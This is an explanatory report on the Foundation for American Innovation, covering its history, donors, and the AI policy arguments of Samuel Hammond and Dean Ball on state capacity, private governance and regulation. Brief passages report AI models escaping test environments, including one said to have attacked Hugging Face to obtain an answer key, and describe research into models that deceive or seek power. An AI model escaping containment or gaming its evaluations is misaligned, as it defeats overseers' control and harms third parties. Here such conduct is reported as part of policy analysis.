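# The Foundation for American Innovation and Its AI Policy

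## From Lincoln Network to the Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-leaning nonprofit technology think tank in Washington, D.C. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later became Lincoln Network, and took its present name in April 2023. Its staff write about artificial intelligence, energy, science and how government operates, and hold events that bring technologists and officials together.

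FAI's AI work matters largely because its people have worked in the White House. Michael Kratsios, a board member in 2023 and 2024 according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation*, now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) discusses his views in that role. Dean Ball helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan at OSTP before he joined FAI as a senior fellow in August 2025.

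Several terms recur in the debates FAI's writers take part in. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human experts across most or all kinds of thinking. FAI and the Trump administration write it "Super Intelligence" and use it more loosely. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

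### The founding and the new name

Garrett Johnson and Aaron Ginn started Lincoln Labs as a meeting place for technology workers with conservative or libertarian politics, who were rare in San Francisco. Kopytoff (2014), in *Silicon Valley's conservatives try to up their game*, described a group of "conservatarians" who wanted small government and fiscal restraint and mostly avoided social issues. Their Reboot conference in July 2014 drew about 200 people, many of them panelists, sponsors and journalists, with Senator Rand Paul as the main attraction. Most of the money came from Generation Opportunity, whose own funding came largely from a group with ties to Charles and David Koch. Google and Microsoft sponsored the conference. Kopytoff dated the founding to 2013, while the organization's tax return gives 2014, perhaps only because the meetups began before the paperwork was filed.

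The group moved from events into policy, and one of its early subjects was Congress's lack of technical expertise. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2019) records a two-year, $245,000 grant for efforts to improve science and technology advice in the legislative branch and modernize Congress's computer systems. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2022) records another $300,000 for the same line of work. By 2022, about half of program spending went to policy research, more than went to a studio that built software for donors' projects.

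Johnson announced in December 2021 that he and Ginn would step back to start a company. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Letter from Lincoln's Founders Announcing the New Leadership Team* (2021), he named Zach Graves, the longtime head of policy, as executive director. Graves has run the organization since the start of 2022 and is now its president and chief executive. Johnson remained board chairman for some years, and Laurent Crenshaw has since succeeded him.

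The new name took effect in the first quarter of 2023, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI's 2022 Annual Report* (2023). Graves and Johnson (2023) explained the change publicly on April 25 in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, writing that the organization had outgrown the word "network" and that they wanted to make technology work for "the American republic". This language differed from the mission stated on the IRS's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, which was still to promote platforms and policies "that advance liberty".

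The research subjects that Graves and Johnson listed in April were government modernization, research in breakthrough technologies and competition with China, but not AI. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research, recommended the first large grant for AI work, $552,500 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". By the summer of 2026, according to Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team*, the AI team was working on frontier models, robotics, nuclear deterrence, surveillance and the power supply for data centers.

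Samuel Hammond, one of FAI's two best-known writers on AI, is an economist who previously worked for the Canadian government and directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank in Washington. He first appears in FAI's tax filings for 2023, as senior economist, and by the second quarter of 2026 he was director of AI policy and chief economist. He writes about how AI will affect institutions, especially state capacity.

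Ball had worked at the Hoover Institution, the Manhattan Institute and the Mercatus Center, and he writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) announced his arrival on August 11, 2025, which Graves described as a return. In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, Graves and Bodach (2026) wrote that he would start at the company on July 6, 2026 and remain a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. Anything he has published since that date is the work of an OpenAI executive who also holds an FAI title, but most of his proposals for regulating frontier AI predate the move.

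### Money and donors

The Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026) reports revenue of just over $500,000 in the first operating year, $5 million in 2024 and around $20 million in 2025. Tax filings support the first two figures, showing revenue of $566,305 in 2015, the earliest year ProPublica lists, and $5.15 million in 2024. They also show that revenue reached $4.4 million in 2021, then fell to $3.9 million in 2022 and $3.7 million in 2023 before growing again in 2024. The 2025 figure is preliminary and unaudited, and ProPublica has no filing for that year to check it against.

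Foundations and nonprofits supplied 56 percent of FAI's 2025 funding, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals 13 percent. If revenue was $20 million, companies and investors gave about $6 million, more than FAI's entire income the year before. Much of the money came from large gifts. FAI had more than 150 donors, and the average gift of $145,000 was almost six times the median of $25,000.

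The supporters that the Foundation for American Innovation lists are unlikely to share a single cause. They include major conservative funders, such as the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations and the Searle Freedom Trust, and two foundations outside conservative philanthropy, Hewlett and Packard. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* (2025) records $1.7 million over two years for a project on the future of the federal government. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund AI safety work, are also listed. The latter's most recent round advised the investor Jaan Tallinn on his grants, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The corporate supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and the venture capital firm a16z, along with DuckDuckGo, Mozilla and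 Yelp, which have long complained about the market power of some of the others.

The worry is that FAI's staff advise Congress and federal agencies on rules that would bind some of the companies that fund their work. The AI industry's political spending makes this worry more pressing. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic and the two founders of a16z. Grants to a think tank differ from election spending, but the same firms have the same stake in the result.

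FAI's dealings with Anthropic show how close the contact can be. In its first-quarter update, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) reported that its general counsel, Tim Hwang, and research fellow Sam Roland had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's suit against the Department of War. They argued that any American company deserves the process Congress set before the government bars it from federal contracts on national security grounds. In its second-quarter update, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) added that its experts had helped Anthropic review how its models handle political conversations. It also announced Frontier Legal Defense, a project under Hwang to protect AI and other emerging technologies from "government overreach". None of this proves that a donor bought a conclusion. Hwang and Roland's argument would also protect companies that never donated to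 FAI, and it set them against an administration that their colleagues try to persuade. Still, outsiders cannot tell how much each company gave, because the published list omits amounts, and individual donors stay anonymous.

FAI's strictest safeguard covers foreign money. It refuses gifts from foreign governments and from any person or firm with substantial ties to a country that the US government lists as a foreign adversary (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela). The policy names TikTok, Huawei, Tencent and DJI. It does not limit money from American AI developers. FAI's protections against their influence are the variety of its donors, the publication of donors' names and the independence of its individual writers.

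### Who speaks for FAI

That independence rests on what FAI calls its open voice policy. Staff may endorse positions, talk to the press and "openly disagree with their peers", provided they remain consistent with the organization's work, values and mission. Many think tanks expect their staff to defend a common line, but FAI as an institution generally takes no position. As hiring picked up, the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) told its supporters that a "growing team means a broader range of views at FAI".

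A paper by Hammond is thus evidence of Hammond's views rather than FAI's. FAI also publishes papers by people outside its staff. Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, University College London and the research institute GovAI, for example, wrote its 2026 paper on exporting American AI. Yet FAI takes credit as an organization for arguments that it does not collectively hold. In its quarterly updates, it combines the work of individual fellows into a single record of "impact" and sometimes says what "FAI has long recommended".

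Lobbying is easier to attribute because FAI has set up a separate body for it. Lincoln Network declared no lobbying on its 2022 tax return. In March 2026, FAI launched FAI Action, a sister organization that advocates for legislation on energy and AI. Gifts to FAI, a 501(c)(3) charity, are tax-deductible, but gifts to FAI Action, a 501(c)(4), are not. A 501(c)(4) does not have to disclose its individual donors, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out in criticizing other AI groups that use the same form. FAI's published list of supporters therefore might not include everyone who pays for the lobbying.

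### Between the investors and the populists

Journalists usually place FAI in the "tech right", the loose alliance of technologists, investors and conservatives who want the American right to promote technological progress. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) traces the phrase to a 2023 post by the writer Richard Hanania about the rightward turn of Elon Musk, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. In *Understanding the Tech Right*, Hanania cautioned that most technology entrepreneurs are not conservative. FAI has embraced the association. It circulated a magazine profile that called it the "Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right", and at the end of 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) described itself as "the center-right's primary vehicle for shaping America's techno-industrial future".

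The alliance has an investor wing that wants little regulation. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, has long favored what Fortune (2025) called an industry-friendly, no-regulation approach. A group backed by Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has pledged more than $100 million to help friendly candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). Populists and social conservatives want more regulation. Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) introduced a coalition that presented parents whose children had been harmed through chatbots and warned Republicans that siding with Big Tech was politically toxic.

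FAI's writers share the investors' impatience with slow permits and licensing schemes, but not the view that government should simply stay out of the way. American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, a 2025 essay that names FAI among Washington's "tech-minded think tanks", makes a similar claim about the technology industry as a whole. It cites a 2017 survey in which only 24 percent of technology leaders wanted a hands-off government, against 63 percent of Republicans, and concludes that technology leaders want a state that "can do things". The essay is sympathetic, and Hwang, now FAI's general counsel, helped to convene the discussion behind it, but its claim fits FAI's own move from Rand Paul's small government to research on state capacity.

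The position is clearest in FAI's work on children and Big Tech. Soham Mehta, a research fellow, wrote in *Lawfare* in early 2026 about a federal framework for online age assurance, the methods websites use to establish whether a user is an adult. A single federal rule could appeal to both wings, since parents would get protection and companies would avoid five different state systems. On phones, Josh Levine and Luke Hogg argue that privacy, security and integration are all valuable, but that pushing for one tends to weaken the others. They use this "mobile trilemma" to look for rules that increase competition with acceptable trade-offs, which means neither leaving Apple and Google alone nor breaking them up. Sophia Bulla takes the same approach to Europe. She faults the EU's two main digital laws for demanding the benefits of technology without its drawbacks, but denies that this makes all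 regulation of large platforms futile.

FAI's staff also associate with both wings. Levine moderated a panel at an antitrust forum held by the Bull Moose Project, a populist group. FAI also joined American Compass, a think tank critical of free-market orthodoxy, for an event on preserving human competence, with speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. FAI's staff do not always support either side. Hammond and his colleague Blaine Dillingham titled a commentary on one Republican AI bill "The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster".

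### Ties to AI safety researchers

FAI's links to people who study catastrophic risks from AI are unusual for a group on the right. MATS's *Samuel Hammond* lists him as a mentor in its program, which trains new AI safety researchers. FAI also runs a network for AI policy professionals with the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group that places technology experts in government. Graves, Ball and Josh Wentzel led an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, because AI may make biological weapons easier to build. The heads of major AI laboratories signed the letter.

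Such links are a political liability, because much of the money for AI safety comes from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Sacks has accused Open Philanthropy of buying "propaganda" about dangerous AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has taken up the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* attacked Horizon, FAI's partner. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, which had hosted Levine, accused effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic of financing left-of-center causes. These attacks targeted FAI's funders and partners.

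*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in The Dossier attacking another group, Humans First, accuses effective altruists of building a conservative front because the right would not listen to them directly. Of the charges made against such groups, this one would come closest to fitting FAI, which has taken money from the same funder, but the comparison is weak. Lincoln Network was about nine years old when Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant, which equaled about 15 percent of one year's revenue. Open Philanthropy later added $423,500 and labeled it an "exit grant", the usual term for a funder's last grant to an organization it is ceasing to support. The two grants total less than $1 million, about a twentieth of what FAI says it raised in 2025.

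## Samuel Hammond's argument about AI and state capacity

Hammond thinks the debate over AI safety focuses too much on what AI will do directly, such as taking jobs or escaping human control, and too little on how it will affect governments. He argued this in three essays for his Substack newsletter, *Second Best*, in August and September 2023, and FAI republished them as *AI and Leviathan* (2023). The title borrows Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace.

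The first essay begins with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly owns cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could get used to living without privacy or line their homes and underwear with lead, or the government could restrict the glasses and inspect everyone. People could not carry on as before, because nobody would give up the glasses while the neighbors kept theirs. Hammond thinks AI has a similar effect because it extracts information that was always present but too faint or too costly to use, and many institutions depend on that information staying hidden.

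### The argument step by step

Hammond does not number his premises, but the essays, especially Part II of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), support this reconstruction:

1. Institutions take their shape from transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding information, striking bargains, and monitoring and enforcing them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms bring work in-house when contractors are hard to watch. Governments likewise tax pollution because the people it affects are too many to negotiate.
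2. AI lowers these costs steeply for almost everyone. Cameras can monitor continuously, and teams of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can bargain and coordinate without shirking.
3. Private actors adopt AI faster than liberal governments do. Procurement rules, judicial review and civil service rules slow agencies down, and constitutional rights bar the state from some uses altogether.
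4. Agencies and courts built for the old costs then face more activity than they can track, while private services replace part of what they provide.
5. Liberal democracy survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to protect people and one too strong for them to resist. Hammond takes this idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A large enough shift in either direction ends it.

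If these premises hold, liberal democracy is on what Hammond calls a "knife edge". On one side is an "AI Leviathan" that keeps order through constant surveillance, and on the other is state collapse. Part III of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes the "techno-feudalist" path he expects if the US government barely changes. Companies and gated communities take over security, arbitration and product safety, and by the 2040s the country is a patchwork of small jurisdictions, only some of them thriving. Hammond cites ride-sharing as one precedent. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to competing platforms. Hammond hopes for a third outcome, in which governments change along with the technology and the law still restrains them.

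Suppose a government agency can read 10,000 filings a year, and companies have never sent many more because each one takes a lawyer several days. AI then cuts the work to minutes, and companies send 100,000. The agency could buy AI to read them, but it would first have to get through procurement, new hiring and perhaps a lawsuit over whether software may do the reading. Until then, it reads one filing in ten. Hammond compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with traffic. He expects AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts too, pushing commercial disputes into private arbitration. He also expects tax authorities to audit a shrinking share of returns as AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated.

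### How well the premises hold

Hammond's argument depends heavily on the third premise, because an agency that adopted AI as quickly as the companies filing with it could keep up. His essays mostly assert that agencies adopt it more slowly. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) offers better evidence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The paper cites a field evaluation of a fraud-detection model in which inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no process for acting on the flags. This supports Hammond because the department failed to make good use of a model that worked.

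But Bullock and his co-authors also report that employers' restrictions and a lack of training slow workers' use of ChatGPT, so companies have a similar problem. Federal agencies had already listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, including analyzing public comments, which is close to the task in the example above. The list didn't include agents that could complete varied and complex work unaided. The lag therefore seems clearer for agents than for simpler tools.

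Government could also gain more from AI than its citizens do. Hammond himself cites a study by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railroads and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor. AI makes monitoring easier still, so it could enlarge the state again. Hammond replies that rights will push the most intrusive uses into private hands. If AI produced a near-perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would still protect a defendant from it, but an employer could secretly record a worker's face. He concludes that this, together with faster private adoption, points to "a net weakening of liberal governments".

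He means that reply to apply only to liberal governments, and it is incomplete even for them. In his own scenario, federal agencies come to rely on private providers for most of their work, and an agency that can buy private surveillance is not much weaker without its own. The 2025 paper is more cautious than the essays. It treats a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan" as separate dangers, and describes an arms race between governments that use AI to see more of society and people who use it to hide.

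Hammond draws on his own change of mind to address whether a stronger state threatens liberty. He was an anarchist as a teenager but came to believe that individual rights and the rule of law historically depended on capable central governments. He contrasts Switzerland, which is highly decentralized but well governed, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left room for the Taliban. The comparison shows that weakening the state does not reliably produce freedom, but not that an AI-equipped state would be safe.

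Bullock and his co-authors take that danger seriously. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022, Tesla had to recall self-driving software that copied human drivers by rolling slowly through stop signs at empty intersections, although police seldom punish people for this. Such "perfect enforcement" could be oppressive if applied to everyone. Better AI could also make enforcement fairer. The Internal Revenue Service audits many recipients of a tax credit for low earners partly because crude software can check their simple returns. More capable systems could examine the complicated returns of the rich. The paper recommends human oversight, privacy-protecting technology and rules that adapt, but these remedies are much less specific than its warnings. In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond said that "some kind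 of surveillance state" was probably inevitable and that the question was how to limit and govern it.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns, as Hammond does, that AI-driven change could outpace political institutions, but it stresses lost jobs, falling wages and concentrated wealth. If those are the main dangers, protecting incomes matters at least as much as reforming agencies.

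### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Hammond had already proposed a large role for government in a May 2023 essay for *Politico*. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), which FAI published a week later, gave the details. It proposed that the government compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies' leaders would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety rules.

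Those rules would sort research into three levels of risk. Companies could continue low-risk work, including work on nearly all existing products, without interference. To build models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) private. They could do the most dangerous training runs only in secure government data centers cut off from outside networks.

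The project would study how powerful models fail, including whether they deceive people or seek power. Researchers would deliberately train some models to misbehave. They would also work on interpretability, which means explaining what happens inside a model. Hammond thought the market neglected this work, and pointed to an OpenAI study that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The study found good explanations for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. He put GPT-4's training cost at $200 million at most and thought several billion dollars would give the government an early look at what was coming.

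Hammond preferred a public project to a pause because he believed AGI would arrive anyway without an "implausible, world-wide crackdown on AI research". He also argued that a pause would delay the experiments needed to learn how advanced models fail. A public project could run those experiments years before companies found such models worth building. He distrusted broad regulation too, because he expected threatened industries to use it to serve their own interests.

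A project to build unusually powerful models could cause the disaster it was meant to study. Hammond accepted that it might produce a superintelligence by accident, but said he would rather test that possibility under controlled conditions. He argued that if controlling AI was as hard as the pessimists believed, either humanity was doomed anyway or the project would produce solid grounds for shutting it down. This argument assumes that the secure facility would contain the models and that officials would stop in time.

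Other people soon used the same analogy for a different purpose. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that the broader Apollo program was a better model. Nolan (2025) reported that former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks had warned that treating the AI race as a Manhattan Project could backfire. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that his project had been for safety, and that a secret federal site for building AI would be "very dangerous" and slower than leaving the work to companies. Yet his 2023 plan included top-secret data centers for training models more powerful than companies could justify. He still wants to study dangerous models but appears to have dropped much of his original plan for doing so.

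### Ninety-five theses and one long reply

*Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024) sets out Hammond's wider views in short claims. He wanted the government to monitor the companies closest to AGI, using the computing power in a training run as a temporary way to identify them. He considered most other proposed AI rules premature and wanted broad deregulation elsewhere. He thought AI progress was accelerating, called the fight over open-source models mostly a distraction, and rejected the choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. He thought the spread of AI was inevitable but superintelligence was not. Two more groups of theses restate *AI and Leviathan*, with the added claim that AI agents of roughly human ability could destabilize most US institutions.

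Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and fears it could cause a catastrophe, responded to each of Hammond's theses in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*. He agreed with 71 and disagreed with 23. Some of the 71 were plain facts or claims only that something "may" happen, and he estimated that he agreed with about 60 percent of the substantial claims. He strongly supported safety tests for training runs costing more than $100 million. He and Hammond both thought the tests would cost too little to shut out competitors.

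Hammond wrote that Congress would need to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Mowshowitz replied that no such Congress exists, and that lawmakers should get a few large decisions right and let the rest of the state react. Hammond also warned that extra review of agencies' AI use, like that required by a Biden administration directive, raised the risk of systemic failure. Mowshowitz thought failure was inevitable without any such policies. He also rejected Hammond's view that AI would raise demand for human workers, because he expected AI mainly to replace them. He noted that the economist Tyler Cowen found Hammond's theses interesting but did not share his view.

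Mowshowitz is persuasive about Congress. Hammond argues that American institutions adapt slowly, so a remedy that requires Congress to move unusually fast depends on part of that problem already being solved.

### Agencies, Congress and electricity

The theses call for "firmware-level" reform of government, meaning changes to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. Hammond also wants governments to give up functions that AI makes obsolete. Much of FAI's practical work also concerns state capacity, since it deals with things the government has decided to do but does slowly or badly.

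His most concrete proposal for agencies, from the Manhattan Project plan, is for the government to build its own computing platform and train models on it for internal use. This would keep sensitive data private and reduce dependence on a few companies. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, his co-author Justin Bullock writes that criminals with AI will outpace agencies that move too slowly, while agencies that move too fast may open the way to AI surveillance. By late 2026 Hammond was warning that untested agents on government systems could have "secret loyalties", so faster adoption would also require better testing.

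FAI's work on Congress, which the Hewlett grants supported, began before its AI program. FAI's proposal to give lawmakers better technical advice would help with the task as either Hammond or Mowshowitz describes it, because Congress would need to understand its decisions about AI even if it made only a few large ones.

Hammond wants the government to fix energy permitting so that companies can build and power data centers in the United States. He told the Center for Humane Technology that China had begun a trillion-yuan (about $138 billion) push to build data centers for its leading technology companies. He treats permitting reform, along with controls on chip exports, as part of a strategy to keep the American lead. State capacity here requires a government that can approve or reject permits quickly, but not necessarily a larger one.

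### From AGI forecasts to "Super Intelligence"

Hammond took his early dates for AGI mostly from other forecasters. In May 2023 he cited a prediction from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that "weak" AGI would arrive in 2026 and a "strong" form with robotic abilities about five years later. That September he used a forecast from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that AGI would match humans on most tasks by 2029. In the 2025 interview he called AGI "quite near".

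The capability forecasts have held up fairly well. In *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, written for FAI in January 2026, Michael Lachanski reported that some FAI scholars thought systems such as Claude Code already met looser definitions of AGI. An AI that could serve as a fully reliable remote worker was still some way off, and the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI was then 2033, about two years later than the date it had given in 2023.

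Hammond's view of existential risk has changed more in emphasis than in direction. In May 2023 he wrote that powerful AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons unless people could be sure of controlling it. But in his September scenario, the largest models proved easy to manage, and the final danger came from political decay, because no government was left around 2045 to stop engineers from switching on a superintelligence. In 2024 he called superintelligence "inherently dangerous and destabilizing", even if aligning it with human intentions turned out to be easy.

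In that scenario, Hammond had predicted that between 2024 and 2027 several weakly autonomous AIs would leak onto the internet and infect computers. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, published on August 12, 2026, he described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of an answer key. Agents were online for six days before anyone detected them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had also reported escapes. Hammond was right that AIs would get loose, although these came from companies' own systems and not from a leak of wormlike malware. The same incidents count against his expectation that control would get easier with scale, although he had set that part of the scenario in 2028 to 2031. By August 2026 he was comparing the state of alignment to a spell the apprentice cannot stop.

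On November 2, 2026, Hammond renamed FAI's AI policy program "Super Intelligence Policy" in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*. He defined super intelligence as "highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions" and may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. He wrote that the best current models already qualified by "any commonsense definition". He said they work in large teams for weeks, find software flaws that people missed for decades, and make major mathematical discoveries for a few hundred dollars.

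Those abilities justify treating frontier models differently from spam filters, which is the main purpose of the new name. But the definition does not specify how many dimensions count, which experts set the standard or how long an agent must persist. The 2025 paper that Hammond co-wrote defined AGI more exactly, requiring performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. The post also refers to "true Super Intelligence", which suggests a higher level that current models have not reached. Hammond has probably broadened the term since 2024, when he called superintelligence avoidable and inherently dangerous. If he still meant the same thing by it, that danger would already have arrived. The broader meaning may do little harm in the name of a program, but a law would need a threshold. The post includes a promise to avoid confusing ordinary algorithms with frontier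 systems, but it also offers, apparently as a joke, a browser extension that changes every "AI" on the internet to "SI", which would relabel ordinary algorithms too.

Lachanski expects much less change in ordinary people's incomes, predicting "modest rather than transformative" gains for the median American through 2035, as measured by output per person. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2001 that accelerating technology would soon push annual US growth above 3.5 percent. Lachanski found that growth exceeded that rate in only two years between 2002 and 2024, during the housing boom and the recovery from Covid-19. He suggests that much of AI's value could reach consumers as cheap or free services that barely register in economic output, or that better entertainment could draw people away from work.

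Lachanski also fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020. Under this model, a quarter of 10 percent annualized growth in 2026 or 2027 would be strong evidence of a break with the past, while 5 percent would not. The model cannot rule out such a break, so his prediction for 2035 rests mainly on judgment. That prediction conflicts with Hammond's 2023 scenario, in which economic activity takes off between 2032 and 2035. FAI's open voice policy allows both views. Lachanski also warns that Washington should not count on AI-driven growth to pay for Medicare and federal debts.

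## Regulating frontier AI and overriding state laws

Dean Ball, like Hammond, thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, but he does not want a government agency deciding which models companies may build or release. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ball said that superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years. He also called AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously". He was less convinced that an AI would seize power by force. He argued that the most successful conquerors of the modern era have been businesses, so an AI that wanted power would have little reason to start a war.

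Ball's April 2026 essay for *The Economist*, *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch*, opens with Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back because of its hacking abilities. In response to people who doubted the danger, Ball pointed out that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft had joined the effort to fix the flaws Mythos found, and that the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair had urgently convened bank leaders. That November, writing in his own name while at OpenAI, Ball (2026) predicted in *The Silent Consensus* that other dangerous capabilities would soon cause similar emergencies.

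Ball opposes a central regulator mostly because he thinks government standards would adapt too slowly to a technology whose makers do not fully understand it, as he argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He expects people to solve its safety problems piecemeal, so rules that prescribe particular safeguards could soon be wrong. He also told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". That position is uncomfortable when applied to bioweapons, because the first disaster could be enormous. Ball would address this by requiring companies to disclose their risks and precautions before anything goes wrong.

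### From disclosure to regulating companies

Ball set out an early version in an October 2024 essay for *TIME* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had quit over safety concerns. They asked frontier developers to tell the public when a model reached a major new capability, to publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, and to release their arguments that a model is safe. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers. The essay was an outline and included no spending threshold or penalties.

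A law of this kind must define whom it covers. Many proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In his private governance paper, Ball objected that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover much smaller companies. Such a threshold can also miss the most capable models. Reasoning models gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run, and thresholds designed before then would not have captured them. Developers also update models almost weekly, which makes it hard to define a single "model" to regulate.

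Ball therefore favors entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics trigger the rules. Such rules could cover the company's security and research practices and all of its models, including those it uses only internally. He developed the idea with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which suggested spending on AI research and development as a trigger. A trigger determines which companies are regulated, but not what they must do or who enforces the rules.

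### Private governance

In an April 2025 paper, Ball proposed that government license several competing private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm, when users misused their models. Ball was then a non-resident fellow at FAI and a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI.

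Suppose a developer called Alder joins. It chooses a licensed certifier, which checks Alder's testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring for criminal use and protection of its model weights. A customer later tricks Alder's model into writing malware that shuts down a hospital, and the hospital sues Alder for negligence. Alder could use its certificate to have the claim dismissed. Without one, the court would consider whether Alder had taken reasonable care to prevent the misuse, and a jury might award damages. The hospital could still sue the customer, who may have no money. Under Ball's proposal, a developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, so the hospital's lawyers would look for evidence that Alder had misled its certifier.

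The protection does not apply if Alder's own AI agent escapes from a test and attacks the hospital, because no user has misused anything. The attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model in 2026 is a case of this kind. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection law would also go ahead, because Ball's bargain covers only torts.

California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a version of the plan in 2025 with SB 813. As introduced, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers and given certified developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage. It did not become law that year.

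One objection is that Alder would look for the most lenient certifier. Ball would have government audit the certifiers and revoke the license of any that overlooked violations, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax ones. But officials would need enough expertise to recognize bad certification, and Ball proposed private certifiers partly because he doubted government could keep up.

The plan also weakens liability. The hospital would recover nothing from Alder even if Alder could have stopped the attack cheaply. Ball justifies this by arguing that the public would get a higher standard of care than the law otherwise requires, and that developers who declined to join would remain open to lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits would give a small company with few assets the least incentive to join, and such a company might also be the least careful.

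### "Be It Enacted"

Ball soon became more comfortable with lawsuits. In *Be It Enacted*, which he published in *Hyperdimensional* on October 2, 2025, as an FAI senior fellow, he wrote of a "change of heart" about the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case. He now thought it would deal adequately with AI harms for at least the next few years. His accompanying bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, contains no liability protection for developers. Under the bill, courts would consider how the developer distributed a model and who had real control over it when the harm occurred.

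The bill has two disclosure duties with separate triggers. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over 36 months must publish a safety and security framework, which sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and when it would stop training or deployment. The second duty is to publish a model specification, which describes how a developer intends its models to behave. It applies to developers with 25 million monthly US users if minors might foreseeably use their products, and to any developer of a language model designed mainly for children. An annex would cover protections for minors.

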